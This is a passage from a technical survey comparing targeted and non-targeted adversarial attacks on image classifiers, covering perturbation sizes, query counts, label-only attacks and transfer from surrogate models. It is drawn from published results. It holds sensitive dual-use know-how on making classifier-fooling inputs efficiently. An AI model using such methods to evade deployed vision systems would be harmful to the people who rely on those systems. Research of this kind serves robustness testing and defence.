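The success rate was at least 99.5% throughout. Running ten times as many iterations reduced the non-targeted perturbation by 6% and the hardest targeted one by 28%. The hardest targeted perturbation was then 45% smaller than Carlini and Wagner's, which was 2.22. Although the photographs were different, this suggests that about half of the sevenfold difference Carlini and Wagner found came from the search rather than the network. A better search might narrow the difference further.

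On the small datasets, DDN's ratios of targeted to non-targeted perturbation size after 1,000 iterations were close to Carlini and Wagner's, at 1.4 and 1.8 on MNIST and 1.9 and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Overall, for undefended networks of that period, reaching a random target took roughly 1.3 to 2.5 times the non-targeted L2 perturbation, and reaching the hardest target took up to about 3.5 times.

### One step compared with many

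With weaker attacks, targeted and non-targeted versions also differ in success rate. Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and an iterated version with steps of 1/256. For both, they searched for the smallest ε that worked and recorded a failure only if no ε did.

| Attack | Dataset | Non-targeted or easiest target | Random target | Hardest or least likely target |
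|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| One step | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| One step | ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Iterated | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterated | ImageNet | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The one-step method calculates a single direction and moves the image along a straight line. A non-targeted attack succeeds if that line enters the region of any wrong class, but a targeted attack needs it to enter the target class's region, and among 1,000 classes it usually misses. A tight limit on perturbation size can't explain these failures, because ε was unconstrained, and a larger ε only moves the image further along the same line. The iterated version recalculates the direction after each step, so its path can bend towards the target.

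Iteration made the targets reachable but did not always find the smallest perturbation. On ImageNet, the iterated method needed a mean L∞ change of 0.03 to reach the least likely class, three times what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. On CIFAR-10's easiest targets, it needed a smaller change than their attack, 0.0078 against 0.0092.

Too few iterations have a similar but milder effect. In the DDN experiments, Carlini and Wagner's attack with only 100 iterations and a fixed c succeeded on every ImageNet photograph when non-targeted. When targeted, it succeeded for 97% of random targets and 66% of the hardest ones.

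When the perturbation size is capped, a single-step non-targeted attack can fail too. In *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021) allowed an L∞ change of 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One step fooled Inception v3 on 66.3% of them, and ten steps fooled it on 99.9%. One step fooled MobileNet, a much lighter network, on 98.3%.

Jung and colleagues also recorded which wrong label each attack produced. Across 16 non-targeted attacks on four networks, 52% of the 64,000 attempts ended in the class that the network had ranked second for the original photograph, and another 12% in the class ranked third. So a non-targeted attack often works like a targeted attack on the second-ranked class, and a target chosen at random from 1,000 classes rarely ranks that high.

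### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image. It has no minimum size for each image, so the useful measure is its success rate on new images at a given size.

Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, built each universal perturbation by going through a set of training images. Whenever the model did not assign the target label to an image with the current perturbation, they added a one-step targeted perturbation for that image. If the sum worked on the image, they scaled it back to the size limit and kept it. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with 5% of the average image's L2 norm made the model assign the target label to more than 80% of images, and perturbations above 10% worked on almost all.

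ImageNet was harder, and the result depended a good deal on the target. These are success rates on test photographs:

| Target | VGG-16, size 6% | VGG-16, size 8% | ResNet-50, size 6% | ResNet-50, size 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% | 59.5% | 46.6% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 91.3% |

A perturbation size of 6% corresponds to a typical change of about 7.7/255 per value. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, made for single photographs and random targets on a different network, averaged about 0.5/255 and always succeeded. Making one pattern work on every image therefore increases the perturbation size far more than choosing the target does. Hirano and Takemoto compared their patterns with random ones of the same size, which succeeded on fewer than 1% of ImageNet photographs. They did not compare them with non-targeted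 universal patterns.

Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, did test both goals, at the same L∞ budget. They worked without access to gradients, which they replaced by sending many different images to the network and querying each only once or twice. Targeted rates for the small datasets are means over all ten targets:

| Network | Budget | Queries per image | Non-targeted | Targeted |
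|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 | 83.6% | Failed |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 90.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 1 | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 2 | 75.9% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1 | 67.5% | 20.6% (one target) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 2 | 71.5% | 44.5% to 51.9% (three targets) |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 66% for targeted attacks on ImageNet with two queries per image, but the highest rate in its results is 52%. The targeted attacks also used more resources. On ImageNet, the two-query version took 4 million queries, while the non-targeted attack used only 40,000 photographs. With equal resources, the gap between the two kinds of attack would probably be wider.

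Success rates varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. On MNIST, one pattern made the model classify all images of other digits as 8s, while the pattern for the digit 1 worked on 1.9% of images. The 100% for the digit 8 is higher than the non-targeted rate of 90.3%. This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because Willmott and colleagues exclude images that already carry the target label from the targeted rate but include the real 8s in the non-targeted rate. Real 8s make up about a tenth of the digits, and a pattern that turns everything into an 8 leaves them correctly classified. That pattern would therefore score about 90% as a non-targeted attack, so the non-targeted search may well have found much the same one.

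### Networks trained to resist attack

All the networks so far were undefended. The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, measured both goals on networks with this and related defences, published between 2017 and 2020. Their attack also adjusts a radius as it goes, but works in four norms. Each cell gives the median non-targeted perturbation and then the median targeted one:

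| Network | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 7 / 14 | 1.41 / 2.28 | 0.134 / 0.201 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in L∞ | 9 / 20 | 1.23 / 1.89 | 0.339 / 0.389 |
| MNIST, training with guaranteed L∞ bounds | 5 / 23 | 0.94 / 1.85 | 0.404 / 0.406 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L∞ | 8 / 19 | 0.61 / 1.03 | 0.032 / 0.055 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with extra data | 11 / 32 | 0.69 / 1.21 | 0.040 / 0.063 |
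| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in L2 | 14 / 27 | 0.91 / 1.38 | 0.024 / 0.037 |

On the defended CIFAR-10 networks, the targeted perturbation is 1.5 to 1.8 times as large as the non-targeted one in both L2 and L∞. For a random target on Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was 1.9 in L2 and 1.4 in L∞, so the defences did not consistently widen or narrow the gap. On the MNIST network with guaranteed bounds, the two L∞ medians are nearly equal, but the L0 ratio is 4.6. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so changing every pixel by almost half the scale can blur the distinction between ink and background. A plausible explanation for the similar L∞ medians is that training raises the non-targeted minimum to that level, where most other labels are also within reach.

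These medians are upper estimates. Pintor and colleagues note that noisy gradients and flat regions in some of the defended networks hinder their attack, and a rival attack did noticeably better on three of the MNIST measurements. For the MNIST network with adversarial training, the rival's L∞ medians were 0.330 and 0.355, a ratio of 1.08 instead of 1.15.

### Measurements from 2026

Few studies of current networks report minimum perturbations for both targeted and non-targeted attacks, because recent benchmarks mostly measure robustness to any error. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran minimum-perturbation attacks in four norms on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They aimed some runs at the nine classes that the network ranked highest after the correct one, but only to guide the search. They counted any wrong label as a success and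 published no separate targeted minima.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues provide the one recent set of pairs among these studies. They trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions, with and without defences. For each collection and resolution they took the most robust network, which had adversarial training in 11 of the 12 cases, and found the perturbation size at which 90% of attacks succeed. Taking square roots of their ratios, which are in squared error, gives L2 ratios comparable with those above:

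| Images | Target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds, 15 classes | Average | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Vegetable seeds, 15 classes | Hardest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Food, 30 classes | Average | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Food, 30 classes | Hardest | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| AI-generated images, 10 classes | Average | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
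| AI-generated images, 10 classes | Hardest | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

A targeted attack with an average target therefore needs a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as large as a non-targeted attack does, similar to the ratio in 2021. The true ratios may be a little lower, since the researchers tuned the step size for non-targeted attacks but fixed it for targeted ones.

They conclude that the extra distance needed to reach a chosen class matters less as images get larger, and they prove a theorem supporting this. If every class occupies at least a share V of the space of possible images, reaching a chosen class takes an extra L2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π), whatever the resolution. For ten classes of equal size, that is 0.86. The L2 norm of a fixed change per value grows with resolution, so the extra distance eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

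The theorem assumes that the images of a class don't occupy an ever smaller part of the space as resolution rises. The researchers' measurements show that they do, so the proof doesn't explain the experimental results. Those results are also less clear than the conclusion drawn from them. The ratio falls steadily for average food targets, but for AI-generated images it ends higher than it began. The absolute gap shrinks in every case when measured as squared error per value, partly because the number of values grows. In plain L2, the gap for average food targets rises from about 1.7 at the lowest resolution to 3.2 at the highest.

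## How many gradient steps and queries each goal takes

Reaching a chosen class usually takes a larger perturbation and more computation than reaching any wrong class. How much more computation it takes depends on whether one counts gradient steps or queries.

### Three different counts

Papers use "iterations" for at least three counts: the updates made before the label first meets the attack's goal (steps to first success), the updates made before the perturbation stops shrinking (steps to convergence), and the queries sent to a hidden model.

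Targeted and non-targeted attacks differ in both gradient steps and queries. DeepFool, a non-targeted attack that stops at its first success, usually takes about two iterations. Labib and colleagues' targeted version takes 23, though it also uses a different update rule. Targeted attacks also converge more slowly. After 100 iterations of DDN, the non-targeted perturbation had nearly stopped shrinking, while the hardest targeted one had not.

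Tables often list a step count that the researcher set in advance, which doesn't show when either attack first succeeded.

The number of queries per step varies from one or two in an attack that tries one random change at a time to 50 or more in an attack that estimates a gradient.

In the results below, ImageNet photographs are 224 by 224 pixels (299 by 299 for Inception networks), CIFAR images are 32 by 32 and MNIST digits are 28 by 28.

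### The loss gradient for each goal

Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability. The cross-entropy loss for a label c is:

L(c) = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ exp(z_k)

The cross-entropy loss L(c) = −log p_c has derivative p_c − 1 with respect to the logit of class c, and p_k with respect to the logit of any other class k. A non-targeted attack increases L(y), where y is the true class, so it lowers the true class's logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises each wrong class's logit with weight p_k. A targeted attack decreases L(t), where t is the target class, so it raises the target's logit with weight 1 − p_t and lowers every other logit with weight p_k.

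For the three-class bird photograph from the start of this report, the weights are:

| Class | Probability | Non-targeted attack | Attack with jay as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (true class) | 0.867 | −0.133 | −0.867 |
| Finch | 0.117 | +0.117 | −0.117 |
| Jay | 0.016 | +0.016 | +0.984 |

The gradient with respect to the image is the sum of the three logits' gradients, each multiplied by its weight. The targeted attack therefore starts with a much larger gradient. The difference grows with the model's confidence. When VGG-19 classified the robin image with 98.23% confidence, the non-targeted weight was 0.018, while the weight for an unlikely target was close to 1.

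This reverses as the attacks proceed, because the non-targeted gradient grows as the true class loses probability, while the targeted gradient shrinks as the target gains it. At p_t = 0.99, the weight on the target's logit is only 0.01. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) avoid this shrinking by dropping the softmax and using the target's logit as the loss, L = −z_t. The derivative with respect to that logit is −1 however high p_t goes, so the loss no longer weakens the gradient with respect to the image. That gradient can still change, because the logit's own gradient varies from one image to the next.

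### What signs and momentum change

Most iterative attacks under an L∞ budget use only the sign of the gradient:

x′ ← x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t))

Every pixel value moves by α, so a gradient one hundredth as strong gives exactly the same step. Momentum adds each new gradient to a running total g, after dividing it by its L1 norm:

g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attack then steps along the sign of g, the running total of gradients. Using the total smooths out changes of direction between steps. Dividing each gradient by its size gives weak and strong gradients equal influence. Without this division, a targeted attack's strong early gradients would count for more than its weak later ones.

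This raises a problem for the usual explanation of why the logit loss works well. Zhao and colleagues attribute its advantage over cross-entropy to the fading gradient. But the cross-entropy gradient for a targeted attack can be written as:

(1 − p_t) × (gradient of the target's logit − weighted average of the other logits' gradients)

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks only through the factor 1 − p_t, which both the sign and the L1 normalisation remove. With exact arithmetic, the gradients of the two losses would then differ only in direction, because cross-entropy, unlike the logit loss, also pushes down the logits of the other classes. The logit loss's advantage must come from that difference, rounding error, or both.

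The non-targeted gradient has the same form, with 1 − p_y in front and an average over the wrong classes, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. In the bird example, finch's share is 88%. This weighting helps explain why so many of Jung and colleagues' non-targeted attacks ended in the class the network had ranked second.

More steps help targeted attacks most when the attacker plans to use the example on another model. Zhao and colleagues found that non-targeted transfer levelled off quickly, while targeted transfer was still improving well past the usual 20 steps.

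### Rounding error before and after success

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very weak gradient can be inaccurate or vanish altogether. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, work out when this matters for each goal. They look at the weight that the loss gives to the gap between the two highest logits. A given rounding error does more harm when this weight is small. If p₁ is the probability of whichever class is currently highest, the weights are:

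| Stage | Weight | Value when the model is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, before success | 1 − p₁ | Near 0 |
| Non-targeted, after success | p₁ | Near 1 |
| Targeted, before success | p₁ | Near 1 |
| Targeted, after success | 1 − p₁ | Near 0 |

(In the third row, Yu and colleagues also subtract the target's probability, but differentiating the loss gives p₁ alone.)

Rounding therefore harms a non-targeted attack before it succeeds, but harms a targeted attack mainly afterwards, when further steps only raise confidence in the target class. In the extreme case, a class's probability rounds to exactly zero, which happens when its logit is below the highest logit by about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

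One way to strengthen a cross-entropy attack is to divide all the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiply them by a scale that the attack recalculates at every step. In tests of 100-step non-targeted attacks on defended networks, one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 79.1% under plain cross-entropy and 40.1% under the rescaled loss, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. A standard combination of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations lowered it to 39.8%, so plain cross-entropy had overestimated the network's robust accuracy by about a factor of two.

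That network is unusual. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the test, rescaling lowered robust accuracy from 67.96% to 65.95%, while the longer combination lowered it to 65.87%. A fixed scale from the group's earlier work had already reached 65.96%, so recalculating the scale at each step made almost no difference. Rescaling also changes how the loss weights the different wrong classes, so some of the improvement may come from a better direction rather than smaller rounding errors. Yu and colleagues ran no targeted attacks, so the targeted half of their analysis is untested.

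### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees a hidden model's probabilities but not its parameters can estimate the gradient by trial. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a small random pattern u to the image, then subtract the same pattern instead, and compare the two scores for the target class. With n/2 such patterns, n queries in all, the estimate is:

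gradient ≈ 1/(σn) × Σ u · (P(t | x + σu) − P(t | x − σu))

Here σ sets the size of the patterns. A pattern counts positively if it raises the target's score and negatively if it lowers the score. The attack then takes an ordinary sign step along the estimate. If each estimate used 50 queries, 10,000 queries would be enough for 200 steps.

They attacked Inception v3 with random targets and an L∞ budget of 0.05, which is about 13 brightness levels out of 255:

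| What the attacker sees | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could see only the label, the attack took more than 200 times as many queries. The experiment included no non-targeted runs for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists published non-targeted averages on ImageNet for the same budget: 1,632 queries with 82.7% success for this kind of gradient estimation, and 401 queries with 99.8% success for Square Attack. The targeted figure is a median from runs of up to a million queries, while the gradient-estimation figure is an average from runs that stopped at 10,000, so the sevenfold difference between them doesn't show how many more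 queries a targeted attack takes.

Square Attack changes random square patches of the image without estimating a gradient. It keeps a change if the loss improves, and uses smaller patches over time. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) attributes much of the attack's speed to its starting pattern, which it finds less efficient on a vision transformer than on Inception v3. SimBA, another random search, tries adding and then subtracting each pattern in a fixed set.

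### How the target affects a random search

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran both random searches on ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, 100 photographs and up to 10,000 iterations. One iteration took one query in Square Attack and about 1.4 to 1.5 in SimBA. Besides an ordinary non-targeted attack, they tried aiming at a random class, and at whichever wrong class was leading after the first few iterations:

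| Attack | Non-targeted | Aimed at a random class | Aimed at the leading wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 14% | 70% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy loss | 81% | 53% | 94% |

Aiming at a random class lowered the success rate considerably, but aiming at the wrong class that was most probable after a few iterations raised it above the non-targeted rate, even though any wrong label would have counted as success. The non-targeted versions of these attacks only lower the true class's probability. That probability can spread over many of the 999 other classes without making any of them the most probable, and the search wastes queries moving towards one class and then another. Choosing a class early prevents this. Aiming at the class ranked second on the unaltered photograph worked nearly as well as waiting a few iterations to choose.

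The advantage disappears if the non-targeted attack has a better loss. Square Attack normally uses the difference between the true class's logit and the highest wrong logit at each iteration. With a limit of 15,000 iterations, that version succeeded on 98.7% of photographs with or without a fixed target. The reversal in the table therefore comes from a weakness in one loss function and isn't evidence that a targeted goal is easier. On two adversarially trained networks, choosing a class early made no significant difference with either attack.

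The same experiment shows how averages can mislead. With cross-entropy and the longer limit, aiming at the leading class reduced Square Attack's mean from 2,601 iterations to 1,791 but raised its median from 335 to 756. The mean counts each failure as 15,000 iterations, so it falls when failures become successes. The median covers only successes, and it rises because the additional successes take many iterations.

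### Paired query counts from 2026

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, give success rates and query counts for both goals on the same networks. Their score-based attack paints thin coloured rectangles over the photograph, adding them one at a time. It then removes one rectangle at a time, tries replacements for it and keeps those that bring the attack closer to its goal. The perturbation is visible, and the budget is the share of pixels it covers, here about 2%. With up to 10,000 queries, a random target for each photograph, and failures counted as 10,000, the results were:

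| Network | Non-targeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

Excluding failures from these means, successful non-targeted attacks took roughly 180, 650 and 680 queries, while successful targeted attacks took roughly 3,000, 4,300 and 3,900, about 6 to 17 times as many. These ratios leave out the hardest targets, which the attack never reached.

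The query limit also matters much more for the targeted goal. Doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 raised non-targeted success on ResNet-50 by 1.6 percentage points and targeted success by 15.8. The comparison is less exact because the rectangles were 24 pixels long for non-targeted attacks and 6 for targeted ones, and because the 2% applied to the average photograph, not to each one. IMPACT, an earlier attack that evolves irregular patches, did better on targeted attacks against ResNet-50, reaching 57.8% of targets with the same limits.

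### Attacks that see only the label

Small changes to an image far from a decision boundary don't affect its label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell which changes bring the image closer to the goal. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that already meets the goal, however different it looks from the original.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack to work on ImageNet, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. For a non-targeted goal, it starts from random noise, which the model nearly always labels differently from the original. For a targeted goal, it starts from any image the model assigns to the target class. At each step, it makes a random move that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small move towards the original, and undoes any move after which the image no longer meets the goal. It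 adjusts the random moves so that about half of them still meet the goal. The moves towards the original have to shrink as the image gets closer to it, and the attack has converged when their size approaches zero.

When run to convergence, the Boundary Attack did about as well as attacks with full access to the model. Its median non-targeted perturbations, converted to L2 norms, were about 1.7 on MNIST, 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave 1.3, 0.15 and 0.18 on the same networks.

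With a limited number of queries, its results can reverse the usual order. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, stopped several label-only attacks at 8,000 queries and counted a success if the L2 norm was below 1.5 on MNIST or 0.5 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Dataset | Non-targeted: median L2 | Success | Targeted: median L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
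| Boundary Attack | MNIST | 4.24 | 1.0% | 1.97 | 4.7% |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 2.84 | 7.6% | 2.12 | 2.0% |
| Sign-OPT | MNIST | 1.18 | 84.0% | 1.75 | 37.4% |
| Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 90.0% | 0.36 | 73.0% |

On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's targeted perturbation was less than half the size of its non-targeted one, probably because the two attacks start from different images. The targeted attack starts from another digit, which is closer to a mostly black picture of a digit than the random noise used in the non-targeted attack. The non-targeted median was the same at 4,000 and 8,000 queries but fell to 2.13 by 14,000. Sign-OPT, a later attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, gets much closer to the minimum perturbation in 8,000 queries. With Sign-OPT, the non-targeted goal is easier than the targeted one on both datasets.

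### HopSkipJump and the effect of the query limit

HopSkipJump improves on the Boundary Attack's random moves. At a point on the boundary, it uses the labels of nearby random points to estimate which direction leads further into the region it wants. It steps that way, then returns to the boundary by moving towards the original. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, ran it for both goals on a vision transformer, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives mean L2 norms:

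| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, non-targeted | 37.8 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 | – |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 61.5 | 44.9 | 23.9 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Sign-OPT, non-targeted | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | – |
| Sign-OPT, targeted | 55.9 | 41.9 | 23.8 | 13.9 | 8.3 |

HopSkipJump needed four times as many queries for the targeted goal, taking 20,000 to reach the perturbation size that the non-targeted attack reached after 5,000. The ratio of targeted to non-targeted perturbation size depends on the number of queries. For Sign-OPT it is only 1.1 after 1,000 queries, when both perturbations are still large, and 3.0 after 10,000. All these perturbations are many times larger than those that white-box attacks find on ImageNet networks, so the searches are unfinished and the ratios can't be taken as ratios of minimum distances.

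Ma and colleagues' own attacks add gradients from surrogate models to guide the search, which helps non-targeted attacks more than targeted ones. At 2,000 queries, the better of their two attacks, using two surrogates, reduced the non-targeted perturbation from Sign-OPT's 25.3 to 11.3, but the targeted perturbation only from 41.9 to 38.4. At 10,000 queries, the best figures were 3.6 for non-targeted attacks and 12.2 for targeted ones. A direction that leads to the target class on the hidden model may not lead to it on the surrogate, in which case their method has to aim at a substitute class on the surrogate.

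### Finding a way into the target class

Recent work on label-only targeted attacks focuses on the start of the search. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) first makes large changes to the target-class image without estimating the boundary, because the image can move a long way towards the original before it is likely to lose the target label. An existing boundary attack can then make the fine adjustments.

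Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how much an example of the target class helps. Their attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so a direction is just a list of plus and minus signs. They took the signs from the difference between the original and another image, then checked whether moving any distance in that direction produced the target label:

| Dataset | Signs from an image of another class | Signs from an image of the target class |
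|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

With more classes, a direction is less likely to reach the target class by chance, and an example image of that class helps more. Even with an example, nine in ten directions fail on ImageNet, so GuidedRay generates many candidates by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to the example, and tests each with one query until one works. Its non-targeted version needs no example and adds noise to the original image instead.

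These are its targeted success rates on undefended networks:

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Target-class examples | 500 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 1 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 1 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 30 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 77.4% |

GuidedRay had a higher success rate than the five other label-only attacks in the comparison at every query limit. RayS, which was designed for non-targeted attacks and uses no example, reached no ImageNet targets in 5,000 queries. GuidedRay almost doubled its ImageNet success rate when it used 30 examples instead of one. However, it reached only 5.7% of targets on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

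5,000 queries is far fewer than the 2.7 million in Ilyas and colleagues' label-only test, but not all of the difference is due to better search. The ImageNet perturbation budget of 0.2 is four times theirs and allows a change of 51 brightness levels, which is easy to see.

The attacks with the lowest query counts build most of the adversarial example before the first query. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a targeted success rate of 93.7% on DenseNet-169, an ImageNet network, with an average of 2.12 queries. Its non-targeted attack on a CIFAR-100 network succeeded 97.8% of the time with an average of 2.19 queries. At about two queries per image, the attacker uses the hidden model for little more than checking that the example works. The targeted attack was less successful on DeiT-Base, a transformer, at 64.1% with an average of 60 queries.

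## Attacks made on one model and tried on another

An attacker who can't query the hidden model has to build the adversarial example on a surrogate model. Non-targeted examples have transferred well since the first tests on large image networks. At first, targeted examples almost never made the hidden model predict the chosen label. Their success rate now depends heavily on the method, the surrogate and the target class.

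### Early tests on ImageNet networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared targeted and non-targeted attacks on five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and gave each a target label far in meaning from its true one. They optimised each example for 100 steps on one network, where the attack always succeeded, and then tried it on the other four. They also built examples on four networks at once, by averaging the networks' probabilities, and tried those on the fifth.

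In the table, the single-surrogate columns give the range over the four possible surrogates:

| Hidden network | Non-targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, one surrogate | Non-targeted, four surrogates | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 94% | 24% |
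| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

Using four surrogates made targeted transfer possible, though far less reliable than non-targeted transfer. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an example that works on several models is more likely to work on another. The similarity of the models probably matters too. When the hidden network was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, and the targeted rate was 38% to 46%. The rates were much lower for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no closely related model among the surrogates.

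The four-surrogate targeted attacks also changed the images more, by a root-mean-square of about 30 brightness levels out of 255, against 17 for the non-targeted ones. With one surrogate, both kinds of attack changed the images by about 23 levels. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a 23-level change has an L2 norm of about 35, whereas white-box attacks on ImageNet networks reach a random target with a norm below 1. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 levels, non-targeted examples still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. Transfer attacks therefore usually use the whole perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest change that works.

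To see why targeted and non-targeted attacks transfer differently, one study mapped the labels that five networks gave to a photograph of an anemone fish as the image moved along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The boundary around the correct label was in nearly the same place for all five networks, but further out they disagreed about the labels. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on this plane, so most target labels did not appear there at all. A perturbation that makes one network mislabel the image is therefore likely to make another mislabel it too, but the second network may well give a different wrong label. The map covers only one plane through one photograph, so it illustrates the difference without measuring it.

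### More steps and harder targets

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues showed that stopping too early caused much of the failure of targeted attacks to transfer. They attacked 1,000 photographs with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Their attacks used momentum, smoothed the gradient, and randomly resized and padded the image at every step. The resizing and padding made the largest difference. A perturbation that has to work at many sizes and positions depends less on the details of one surrogate model.

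These are targeted success rates on the hidden network after different numbers of steps:

| Surrogate and hidden network | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to DenseNet121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet50 to DenseNet121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet50 to VGG16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet50 to Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
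| VGG16 to DenseNet121 | Logit | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% |
| VGG16 to DenseNet121 | Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Inception v3 to DenseNet121 | Logit | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

Non-targeted transfer levels off much sooner than targeted transfer, so earlier papers that stopped both attacks at 20 steps or fewer, while targeted success was still rising, overstated the gap between them. Stopping early also hid differences between targeted attacks. When attacks were transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the success rate with the logit loss was only 2.4 percentage points higher than with cross-entropy after 20 steps, but 29.9 points higher after 300.

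More steps don't always help. Cross-entropy attacks made on VGG16 had little or no success at any step count tested. Even with the logit loss and 300 steps, the success rate on DenseNet121 ranged from 5.3% to 72.5%, depending on the surrogate.

When attacks used several surrogates, some of them similar to the hidden network, the choice of loss function made little difference. After 100 steps, the average targeted success rate over six hidden networks was 88.1% with the logit loss and 87.7% with cross-entropy. Under these favourable conditions, targeted attacks transfer about as reliably as non-targeted attacks often do from a single surrogate.

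Zhao and colleagues also varied how highly the model ranked the target class for the original photograph:

| Rank of the target | Logit loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 83.8% | 89.9% |
| 10th | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| 200th | 75.0% | 49.7% |
| 500th | 71.0% | 43.1% |
| 800th | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| 1,000th | 52.8% | 25.1% |

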